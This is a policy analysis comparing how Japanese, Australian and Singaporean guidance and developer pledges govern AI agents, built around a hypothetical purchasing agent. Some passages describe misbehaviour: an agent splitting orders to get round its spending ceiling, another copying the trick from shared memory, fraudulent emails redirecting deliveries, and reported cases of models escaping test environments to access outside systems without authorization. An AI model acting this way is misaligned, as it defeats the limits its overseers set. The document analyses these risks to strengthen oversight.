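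Another footnote defines agentic AI as a broader concept, a goal-driven system that decides and acts through several agents. This matches the OECD's usage, but the main part contains no separate advice for such systems.

Physical AI is the other new term. In the provisional translation, it means a system that takes in information through sensors, works out a strategy for an objective people have given it, and "acts on those strategies without human intervention". Kitahama Partners point out that the fuller Japanese definition specifies physical action through motors or similar parts, such as moving or processing things, and does not mention human intervention. A warehouse robot that waits for a worker's approval before lifting a pallet is therefore physical AI under the Japanese text, but someone who reads only the English could reasonably conclude that it is not. The purchasing agent is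 not physical AI in either version, even though its orders lead to boxes being moved around a warehouse.

The principles that follow these definitions remain general. Firms should ensure "controllability that allows humans to control AI as necessary", taking account of the severity and likelihood of harm. To prevent unfair results, they should consider having people intervene "rather than letting AI make the decisions alone". They should also log inputs, outputs and the reasons for decisions, as far as data volume allows. The purchasing agent takes only about 1,000 actions a day, so the wholesaler could log all of them.

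A footnote in the main part about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right, is also useful for agents. It recommends that anyone who approves an AI system's judgment first consider the grounds for it independently. A manager who has approved 39 sensible orders from an agent since the morning will be inclined to approve the fortieth without much thought. Following this advice, the manager would check the stock of paper before looking at the agent's proposal.

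The chapter for firms that use AI suits agents least. It advises them to "use AI output after confirming various risk factors" and to take responsibility for deciding whether to use the output in their business. This is good advice for a chatbot's draft, but the purchasing agent's output is an order that reaches the supplier before a manager can confirm anything. Following the advice literally would require the wholesaler to have a person approve every order, while a looser reading would allow almost any arrangement.

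It is also unclear which chapter the wholesaler should follow. The guidelines address developers (who build AI systems), providers (who build those systems into products or business processes for others), and business users. A wholesaler that buys a finished agent is a business user. If its own staff connect the agent to the inventory system and choose its tools, they are doing much of a provider's work, though without an outside customer. MIC and METI accept that one firm may have several roles, so a careful wholesaler would read the chapters for both providers and business users.

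### What the appendix adds on risks and controls

Most of the new material on what can go wrong with agents, and what to do about it, is in the appendix.

| Addition in version 1.2 | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Definitions of AI agent and physical AI | Main part, Part 1 |
| Definition of agentic AI | Main part, footnote |
| Examples, such as an airline's booking agent and a warehouse robot | Appendix 1 |
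| Risks of agents and physical AI | Appendix 1 |
| Advice on human judgment and on least privilege | Appendix 3, for developers |

According to Kitahama Partners, the appendix warns that an agent's mistakes can lead to unintended orders or deleted files, whereas a chatbot's mistakes would mostly spread false information. Agents also take in material from more sources and connect to more outside systems, which gives attackers more ways in and makes it easier for confidential data to leak. Their complexity makes faults harder to find and repair, and they make it easier for criminals to write malicious code. For physical AI, the appendix adds that a robot may collect personal information as it works and may still hold that information when the firm discards the machine.

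The wholesaler faces these risks, and the unintended order is almost exactly its case. However, the appendix mostly presents them as worse forms of risks that other AI systems already have. The list of risks in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) has no entry for agents, and the warning about unintended orders comes under incorrect outputs from hallucination, where a model makes something up. An agent that splits a $9,000 purchase to get under its $5,000 ceiling has found a way around a rule, without making anything up or being attacked. That behavior is hard to place anywhere on the list, and a firm that worked through the list entry by entry could easily miss it.

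The advice on human judgment is better. Firms should rank the matters that may need a person's decision by importance, then choose which ones will require it. Kitahama Partners stress that this does not mean a person must always decide, since the firm would then lose the benefit of using an agent. The appendix gives example criteria for choosing. The wholesaler might let the agent reorder paper from its usual supplier but require approval for a new supplier or a changed delivery address. This is much more practical than the OECD's call for safeguards "appropriate to the context", because the manager has a specific task, which is to list the decisions that need a person.

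### How least privilege ended up in the appendix

Under least privilege, the purchasing agent could read the suppliers' emails but not the payroll files, and could create orders but not delete old ones. This advice was nearly left out of version 1.2, and the minutes of METI's expert group help explain what happened to it.

METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 10 February, record a suggestion to add advice on minimising an agent's permissions and isolating the environment in which it runs. The commenter reasoned that agents keep working without anyone's involvement, so the firm needs a way to contain the effects when one behaves unexpectedly. The commenter also questioned whether such advice belonged in the guidelines, since it partly concerned general security principles. Another comment was that the guidelines could mention agents, but that it would be better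 to leave the definition and the specific risks until a later year.

The group discussed the subject again on 5 March. According to METI's *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026), one suggestion was to add specific measures to the security clause in the main part, which called only for "reasonable measures". An example was sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything important). Another suggestion was to add a basic statement on how to divide responsibility between agents and people.

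The ministries added the definition and the risks without waiting another year. But the security clause in the main part still recommends only that firms "take reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". The main part also advises firms to settle by contract who is responsible for what, which helps the wholesaler and its software supplier but does not help the manager decide which choices to leave to the agent. Oh-Ebashi (2026), another law firm, reports that the advice on least privilege went into the appendix.

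A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that principles should last while technical advice goes out of date quickly, and the ministries can revise the appendix every year without reopening the principles. NIST planned profiles instead of a longer framework for much the same reason. Japan's version has the advantage that the general text and the specific advice share a title and date, so a firm that has one will at least know that the other exists.

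The businesses that need this guidance may not read it. Appendix 3 is for developers, but in the wholesaler's case the deployer grants the permissions. Kitahama Partners recommend that firms using AI begin with Appendix 5, which is for business users. MIC and METI do say that each kind of business should understand the precautions for the others, and a developer that follows Appendix 3 may sell an agent with narrow permissions by default. But the wholesaler can widen them in an afternoon, perhaps because the agent keeps requesting a file it cannot open.

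The ministries also supply a checklist, which small firms are quite likely to rely on. It is available only in Japanese and summarises the main part of the guidelines, which does not mention least privilege, so a firm could presumably tick every box without setting any permissions. A separate worksheet on specific measures might lead firms to consider permissions, but the ministries invite them to choose only the items they need. Version 1.2 therefore passes the substance test for firms that read the appendix closely, but much less clearly for the small firms the ministries were worried about.

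### Australia's six practices for firms

Australia's National AI Centre, a federal body that encourages businesses to use AI, published its *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025. The voluntary guidance has six practices and comes in two versions, a short one for firms just starting out and a longer one for specialists. All six practices apply to the purchasing agent, but each leaves the manager with decisions specific to agents.

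| Practice | What the wholesaler would do | What it would still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Name a manager responsible for the agent | Whose authority the agent uses when it signs in and buys |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Consider suppliers who might act on a mistaken order | How to cancel an order that the agent has already sent |
| Measure and manage risks | List errors, fraud and overspending | What the agent can reach besides the ordering system |
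| Share essential information | Tell suppliers that they are dealing with AI | Whether suppliers' own agents will notice or use that information |
| Test and monitor | Run trial orders and check the results | How to detect a bad sequence of actions behind a good result |
| Maintain human control | Let a person intervene and override the agent | Which actions need approval beforehand |

The Japanese discussion produced three controls that matter for agents: least privilege, an isolated environment, and a ranking of the decisions that need a person. A firm that followed only the six Australian practices would probably adopt only one of them.

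A firm that takes "maintain human control" seriously has to decide when a person should step in. It will soon find that checking every decision takes too long, so it will rank decisions by how much they need human review, though it may rank them badly.

The manager is less likely to think of least privilege. The obvious risks of an agent that buys paper are wrong quantities, high prices and false invoices, and a spending limit deals with much of that. The manager won't list the payroll files, which have nothing to do with buying paper. They are at risk only because someone gave the agent an ordinary employee's account that can also open them. The manager has no particular reason to check for this, though a security engineer would do so at once.

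The practices partly cover isolation. A firm that tests its agent before launch will probably use a copy of the inventory system, which is a form of isolation. The practices give the firm less reason to keep the agent apart from other systems after the trial, when an accidental deletion would destroy real records.

### Separate texts for Australian public servants

In Australia, only public bodies have official advice on agents written for them. New South Wales issued its guidance in October 2025, the same month as the federal AI guidance for firms. The federal government followed with an addendum on agentic AI for public bodies in June 2026.

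This division makes some sense because a government knows which systems its departments run and which rules they already follow, so it can give them specific guidance that would be difficult to write for every business in the country. It can also learn from its own mistakes before it advises others. Firms benefit indirectly too. A company that wants to sell agents to the government will have to answer the questions departments have been told to ask, and may well keep the same safeguards in the version it sells to wholesalers.

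The public-sector texts are of doubtful benefit to a firm that only buys agents. It would have to know that they exist and work out which provisions make sense outside a government department. Their legal weight is also uncertain. A supplier suing the wholesaler over a mistaken order could cite them as evidence of what a careful organisation does. The wholesaler would reply that it had followed the guidance for businesses, and a court might well find that reasonable. Japan avoids this difficulty because its guidelines apply to both companies and public bodies.

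### The advice to start with low-risk tasks

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agentic AI. One of its recommendations is to start with low-risk tasks. This advice is sensible and easy to remember, which helps small firms with no security staff, but it is harder to apply than it sounds.

An agent's risk comes mostly from what it can reach and change, which is hard to tell from the name of its task. The wholesaler's agent buys printer paper, which seems low-risk, but it reads email from strangers and can spend $200,000 a day. An agent that can only read a folder of legal contracts and write a summary can do much less damage, even though its task sounds more dangerous.

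A cautious wholesaler would therefore begin with low-risk permissions. For the first month, the agent might only draft orders for an employee to send. It could then place orders of up to $200 with three existing suppliers. At 40 orders a day, the firm could lose at most $8,000 a day. The firm would raise the limit as it gained confidence in the agent.

A successful trial should give the firm only limited confidence. Suppose the agent places 800 small orders over four weeks without a serious mistake. By a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be almost 0.4%, or about three a month. That rate may be acceptable for $200 orders but not for $5,000 ones. The trial also provides almost no evidence about fraud, because criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can spend only $200 at a time. Attacks are likely to begin after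 the trial, when the firm has raised the limit and people have stopped watching closely.

### Agents that deal with other agents

Everything so far concerns one agent and the firm that runs it. The purchasing agent may also deal with suppliers' sales agents and share memory with other agents inside the wholesaler. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argue that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

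They describe six ways a group of agents can fail. Errors can cascade from one agent to the next, and agents can misunderstand one another's messages. Agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at once, so having one check another's work adds little. Agents may also agree with one another too readily, misjudge what other agents know or intend, or pursue goals that partly conflict. If the wholesaler used a second agent to check the first one's orders, and both ran on the same model, a disguised instruction that fooled one could quite possibly fool the other.

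That report deals with agents controlled by a single organisation, which can see and reconfigure all of them. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute produced a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute on interactions between agents from different organisations, where no single firm has that control. The wholesaler can inspect its own agent's log, but it cannot see the instructions a supplier gave its sales agent. Neither firm has tested the two agents together, though each may have good evidence that its own works. If the agents settle on a strange price after 300 messages, it may be impossible to tell which one went wrong.

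Testing every combination would also be impractical. If the wholesaler buys from 30 suppliers and each has an agent, the wholesaler's agent takes part in 30 pairings. If all 31 agents can deal with one another, there are 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 pairings. That count excludes groups of three and any retesting after a model is updated.

A problem could also spread between agents inside one firm. Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents splits a $9,000 order in two, the ordering system accepts both halves, and the agent records this in a memory it shares with the agent that buys cleaning supplies. The second agent always kept to its spending ceiling in the firm's tests, but it now has an example of another agent getting around the rule. If it does the same, the firm will overspend even though each agent passed its own test. The firm would therefore need a limit on total spending that holds however many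 agents try to get around it.

The general guidelines are weak on this point. A firm following the Australian guidance to "test and monitor" would catch the problem only if it tested its agents together. Japan's guidelines go a little further. The main part advises firms to inform those affected about risks that may arise when an AI system works with other AI systems over the internet, and a footnote on agentic AI in the appendix warns that connected systems could become uncontrollable. But informing people about a risk doesn't test for it, and the wholesaler's two agents could pick up each other's habits without using the internet, because they share a memory inside the firm.

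## Singapore: a separate framework for agents and its use of human checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore issued a framework for agents, separate from its existing general AI framework for companies. It is for any organisation that deploys agents, unlike Australia's advice on agents, which is for public bodies, so it would suit the wholesaler even if the firm bought its agent ready-made. The framework also covers in some detail when an agent should stop and wait for a person's approval, which the general guidelines mostly leave to the firm.

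### Three forms of oversight in the 2020 framework

Singapore's general framework is the 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator. It describes three forms of human oversight. With a person in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations and nothing happens until the person decides, as when a doctor uses AI to suggest diagnoses. With a person over the loop, the AI acts on its own while someone supervises and can take control, much as a driver can change the route a navigation system has planned. With a person out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody can override it.

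To choose between them, a firm estimates how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. PDPC gives the example of an online shop that recommends food. A poor recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop.

This method suits a system that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. The purchasing agent makes about 25 tool calls per order, and they vary a lot. Suppose it reads an email announcing a new delivery address for the firm's orders, saves the address, and orders paper two days later. Someone who rated each step separately would find little risk, because reading the email changes nothing, a saved address is easy to correct, and the order is for the usual paper at the usual price. But if the email came from a fraudster, the firm has paid for a delivery to somebody else's warehouse.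 *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action.

No single form of oversight fits the whole agent either. Keeping a person in the loop would mean 1,000 approvals a day. A supervisor over the loop would have to spot the bad address among hundreds of routine steps that each take seconds, whereas a driver has the whole journey to reconsider the route. With people out of the loop, nobody could stop a mistaken order. The wholesaler needs approval for some actions and supervision for the rest.

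PDPC's text allows for such a mixture. A firm could treat each kind of action as a separate decision, and PDPC suggests in a footnote also considering whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it would not be in high-speed financial trading. A thoughtful reader could work out a lot from this, but PDPC offers no method for dividing a chain of actions into decisions or for judging their combined effect.

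### What the 2026 framework counts as an agent

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the new framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. The press release from her ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as an extension of the 2020 framework and as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises on deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the communications and media regulator, wrote the framework and revised it in May.

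The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and lists common features instead. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal set by a user. The purchasing agent has all of these features. In the framework, an agentic AI system is software made up of one or more agents, so the term covers the wholesaler's single agent, which the Japanese and OECD definitions of agentic AI would leave out.

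The framework focuses on agents built on generative AI. IMDA mentions that other software agents follow fixed rules, but gives no guidance for them. This scope is narrower than Japan's definition and avoids that definition's problem with spam filters. A looser list of features would be a poor basis for a law, since a company could dispute what "some degree" means, but this matters little in voluntary guidance, as with Japan's broad definition.

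IMDA's distinction between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed) is more useful in practice. An agent that follows a strict procedure but can pay any supplier has little autonomy and a large action-space. One that plans its own research but can only read files has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. The OECD definition refers only to "levels of autonomy" and leaves out action-space.

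### The four parts

The framework's advice begins with assessing and limiting risks before deployment. IMDA recommends first asking whether the task needs an agent, since ordinary scripted software suits some tasks better. Reordering one brand of paper from one supplier may well be such a task. If the firm still wants an agent, it should consider what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. IMDA points out that changes are harder to undo when they create obligations to others, such as a contract or sale, and a purchase order creates this kind of obligation.

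The firm should then give the agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a manager who can sign for only $2,000 could not give it a $5,000 limit. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. Unlike in Japan's guidelines, the advice on least privilege is in the main text, which is for organisations that deploy agents.

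The part on human accountability covers the division of duties and the checkpoints, and the next part covers technical controls. The firm should test whole workflows as well as final results, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should. It should repeat these tests, because an agent may behave differently each time, and test agents together if they will work together. It should then introduce the agent gradually and log its actions. These recommendations fill several of the gaps in the NIST framework's advice on measurement.

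The last part concerns the people who use or deal with the agent. They should know what it can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with it also need training, partly to keep their own skills, so that someone at the wholesaler can still buy paper if the agent fails.

### Who is responsible for what

IMDA describes a chain from the model developer through the providers of platforms, applications and tools to the deployer and the end users. It does not assign each a fixed share of responsibility. It says the deployer should use its contracts to settle matters such as security, performance and data protection. The deployer should also ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access keys that open only certain systems. If a supplier does not offer them, the deployer should look for another product or give the agent less to do.

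Inside the organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for, security staff look for weaknesses, and product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Users follow the firm's policies and report problems. This division makes sense for a bank, but at a small wholesaler the manager who chose the agent may also set its permissions and approve its orders. That manager will probably be reluctant to conclude that the agent was a bad choice.

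Whatever the contracts provide, IMDA states that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable" for what the agents do. A legal summary, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, changes this to "legally accountable", but a voluntary framework cannot create liability. Contract and negligence law would decide whether the wholesaler had to pay for the 10,000 unwanted boxes. Still, a firm that claims to follow the framework cannot also claim that only the agent's developer is accountable for the order.

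### The May 2026 update

Version 1.5 came out on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on the January text. It adds risks that arise when agents interact, such as agents working towards conflicting goals or pricing agents at different firms drifting towards higher prices together. It now counts system complexity and the use of agents run by outside suppliers as risk factors. It also recommends that firms review an agent again after changes such as a new model.

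The most important changes concern oversight. In January, IMDA recommended regular audits of whether human oversight was effective, but it did not explain how to do them. The May version suggests tracking how often approvers reject or modify the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A very low rejection rate or very quick responses may mean that approvers are no longer reading the requests. For high-risk actions, firms can require a written reason for each decision. If the approver cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

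The update also includes company case studies. In one, the software company Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
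| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing; people do the work |

This applies the 2020 framework's idea better, because Dayos chose a form of oversight for each type of action instead of one for the whole system. Its scoring of the first group is debatable, though, because it treats access requests as fully reversible. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it cannot recover files that an impostor copied in the meantime, and a review every two weeks would probably come too late to prevent the copying.

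Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total of the bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers. A fraudster who deceived the agent still couldn't make it transfer more than the maximum. Payroll suits this method unusually well because the company knows the total in advance to within a few per cent. Purchasing is less predictable, so the wholesaler would need a wider margin.

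### Where to put the checkpoints

A human checkpoint is a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. IMDA suggests placing checkpoints before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and letting users add their own, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. It doesn't recommend requiring approval for every action. The wholesaler bought its purchasing agent to save time, but 1,000 approvals a day at 30 seconds each would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so it would need a full-time employee to give them.

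Suppose five of the agent's 40 daily orders are for $1,000 or more. A manager who spends two minutes reviewing each one needs only ten minutes a day. But nobody reviews the other 35 orders, which could total nearly $35,000 if each is just under $1,000.

| Arrangement | Manager's time per day | Spending that nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all 1,000 actions | 8 hours 20 minutes | None |
| Approve all 40 orders | 80 minutes | None |
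| Approve the five orders of $1,000 or more | 10 minutes | Nearly $35,000 on a normal day |
| The same, with a $10,000 daily limit on unapproved orders | 10 minutes, and more if the agent reaches the limit | At most $10,000 |

Even the $35,000 figure holds only if the agent behaves normally. The checkpoint depends on the size of each order, not the number of orders, so a malfunctioning agent could place 300 orders of $900 each and spend $270,000 without triggering it.

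A cumulative limit closes this gap. The ordering system keeps a running total of unapproved orders and holds the next one if it would take the day's total above $10,000. The runaway agent would then stop after its eleventh order. If small orders normally come to about $6,000 a day, the limit would rarely hold up legitimate orders. The firm should also set a monthly limit, because a fraudster who took $3,000 on each of 20 working days would collect $60,000 without pushing any day's total to $10,000.

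IMDA's examples of checkpoints mostly concern one action at a time, so they give less help with limiting total spending. The clearest model for such a limit is Terminal 3's payroll. IMDA's list of irreversible actions is also awkward for the wholesaler. It includes sending communications and making payments, which, read literally, would cover every order and every email to a supplier. These are only examples, so the firm may set a threshold instead, but it has to work out for itself what the threshold lets through.

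Spending limits would not catch the false delivery address, because the order that follows it may be small and ordinary. IMDA's advice on unusual actions is more useful here. A changed address should require approval whatever the order is worth. The manager could phone the supplier on a number the firm already has to confirm the change, which would add perhaps a few minutes of work a week.

### How people supervise agents in practice

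How well human checkpoints work depends on what people do when an agent asks for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), one of the larger studies of this question, analysed millions of interactions. Many came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

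Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable reading, and this kind of supervision resembles the 2020 framework's person over the loop. But the interruptions are weak evidence of safety, because people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People may interrupt an agent often to get better code and still miss a dangerous command.

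The same study found that, among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The purchasing agent's 40 orders alone make up 4% of its actions. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it, so how they oversee agents may be a poor guide to purchasing.

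Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This proves little by itself, because most of the requests were probably harmless. So Anthropic also had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

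An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with that check as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people might well be more careful with their employer's money. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment is hard to explain by the setting alone.

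People without a software background did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and deleting things. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and the rest set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action.

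The rules worked worst, blocking 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points fewer than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and they then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Yan's result is evidence against the idea that fewer requests automatically get more attention, since people with rules saw about 11 requests instead of 18 and still let more unwanted actions through. The experiment cannot show why, because the three arrangements differed in several ways. It also included only 18 actions, so it provides little evidence about what happens after the fiftieth.

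The content of approval requests also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show the user what would happen. For example, it might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script would delete. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their supervision with risk, trust and time pressure, and the study warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

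Besides fatigue, there is automation bias, which can affect even somebody who sees very few requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Cutting the manager's approvals from 1,000 to five should reduce fatigue a good deal, but it may do nothing for automation bias, which could even grow as the agent improves and the manager sees fewer mistakes.

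### Whether checkpoints become a formality

One objection to human checkpoints is that people will end up approving whatever the agent proposes. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces this objection to Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the monitoring work they do worst, and to Green, who argued in 2022 that human oversight of government algorithms works as a rubber stamp. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise agents while trying to do their own work. Attackers could exploit this too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work anticipating attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

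If the objection is right, a checkpoint could be worse than having no checkpoint. The wholesaler might raise the agent's spending limit because a manager approves the large orders, and then blame the manager when a bad order gets through.

Some of IMDA's answers to this problem are good. It recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk. In another case study, Tencent has its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. IMDA also suggests that people might edit an agent's plan before it starts, instead of only approving or rejecting single steps. Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests gives this some support. Many of the users who rejected plans probably just wanted something different, but they had at least read the plan. The purchasing agent could propose the day's orders each morning,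 and the ordering system could then block any order the manager had not approved.

Another remedy is for the manager to decide how much paper the firm needs before opening the agent's proposal, much as Japan's guidelines advise. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI, though people preferred designs that did not require it. Deciding first would be practical for five orders but intolerable for 1,000 actions.

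The advice to track rejections may not help a small firm tell whether its manager is checking orders. At five approvals a day, the manager makes about 100 decisions in a month of 20 working days. If 1% of orders are wrong, there is a 37% chance that a month will have no wrong orders (0.99¹⁰⁰). In such a month, a perfectly careful manager and one who never looked would both reject nothing. Response times are more informative, because nobody can check an order against the stock records in three seconds, but a slow response may only mean that the manager was away.

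A better test would copy Anthropic's experiment. Every week or two, the firm could add a fake bad order to the queue, with the ordering system set to block it whatever the manager decides. A manager who missed most of ten such orders would be providing little protection. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, comes close to this by recommending a check before deployment that human approval works as intended. Repeating the check months later would matter more, because attention is likely to have faded by then.

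The framework's best answer to the objection is its preference for limits that software enforces, rather than its advice on checkpoints. A $10,000 limit works as well on the three-hundredth order as on the first. If permissions already cap the loss, a careless approval costs the wholesaler much less, and the manager can concentrate on the few things a spending limit cannot check, such as whether a new delivery address is genuine. Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from less friction, but the evidence mostly supports its argument, and IMDA's framework does not require approval of every action.

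It is harder to establish whether firms follow the advice. The case studies are the companies' own accounts and may describe controls the companies would have adopted anyway. Dayos and Tencent both explain which actions need a person's approval, but neither reports how often that person refuses.

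## Codes and pledges by AI developers

The national guidance so far mostly helps organisations that use AI. Since 2023, governments have also persuaded the companies that build the models to accept codes and pledges. These could help the wholesaler considerably, because it cannot retrain the model behind its purchasing agent and has few ways to test it. Under most of them, however, whether a system is covered depends on how advanced its model is, not on what the model's tools and permissions let it do.

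### The G7, Canadian and Seoul texts

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, published its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code has much the same scope as the guiding principles that Osmond and Jego criticise, covering "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and generative AI. Its content is broader than this scope suggests. The risks that developers should assess include the effects of "system interaction and tool use", such as a capacity to control physical systems, though the code does not explain how to limit tool use. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code, and about 20 organisations published answers in the first round. The scheme makes their answers easier to compare, but the OECD does not verify them.

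Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 is for firms that develop a generative AI system with general-purpose capabilities or manage its operations. Managing operations includes putting a system to work, controlling access to it and monitoring it, all of which the wholesaler does. The code therefore covers deployers more clearly than the G7 code does, and it is not limited to the most advanced models. But its advice to deployers mostly suits systems that produce content. It asks them to watch for harmful uses and label systems that people could mistake for a human. Its call for usage controls where needed is the closest it comes to addressing permissions. The government meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI law, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

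At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. These cover "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that match or exceed the most advanced models. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Signatories should also consider the context in which they deploy a model, which could include its tools and permissions. By the end of 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, now requires the largest developers to publish one. The Seoul text has probably had more practical effect than the other two, although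 a framework describes what a company intends to do and is weak evidence of what it does.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some news reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Sundar Pichai for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both accepted the Seoul commitments and sell tools for building agents, or any company from outside the United States.

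The text is about a page long. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and asks for "four layers of controls and auditing" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The company's own controls matter most for agents. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue what people want) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model can get into another system only through tools, so this promise is in effect about agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the promise to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which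 its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

The company should then "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. The team's authority is important because a team that can only report problems may not change much. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

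An independent auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls are working. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the pact names no auditors, so presumably each company will choose its own. A larger weakness is that the auditor examines controls the company has defined. If a company's control against hacking is to refuse requests for malicious code, an auditor could send 1,000 such requests and confirm that the model refuses them, without testing how it acts when connected to a mailbox. Wheeler's complaint that the companies can set the scope of their own oversight applies most strongly here.

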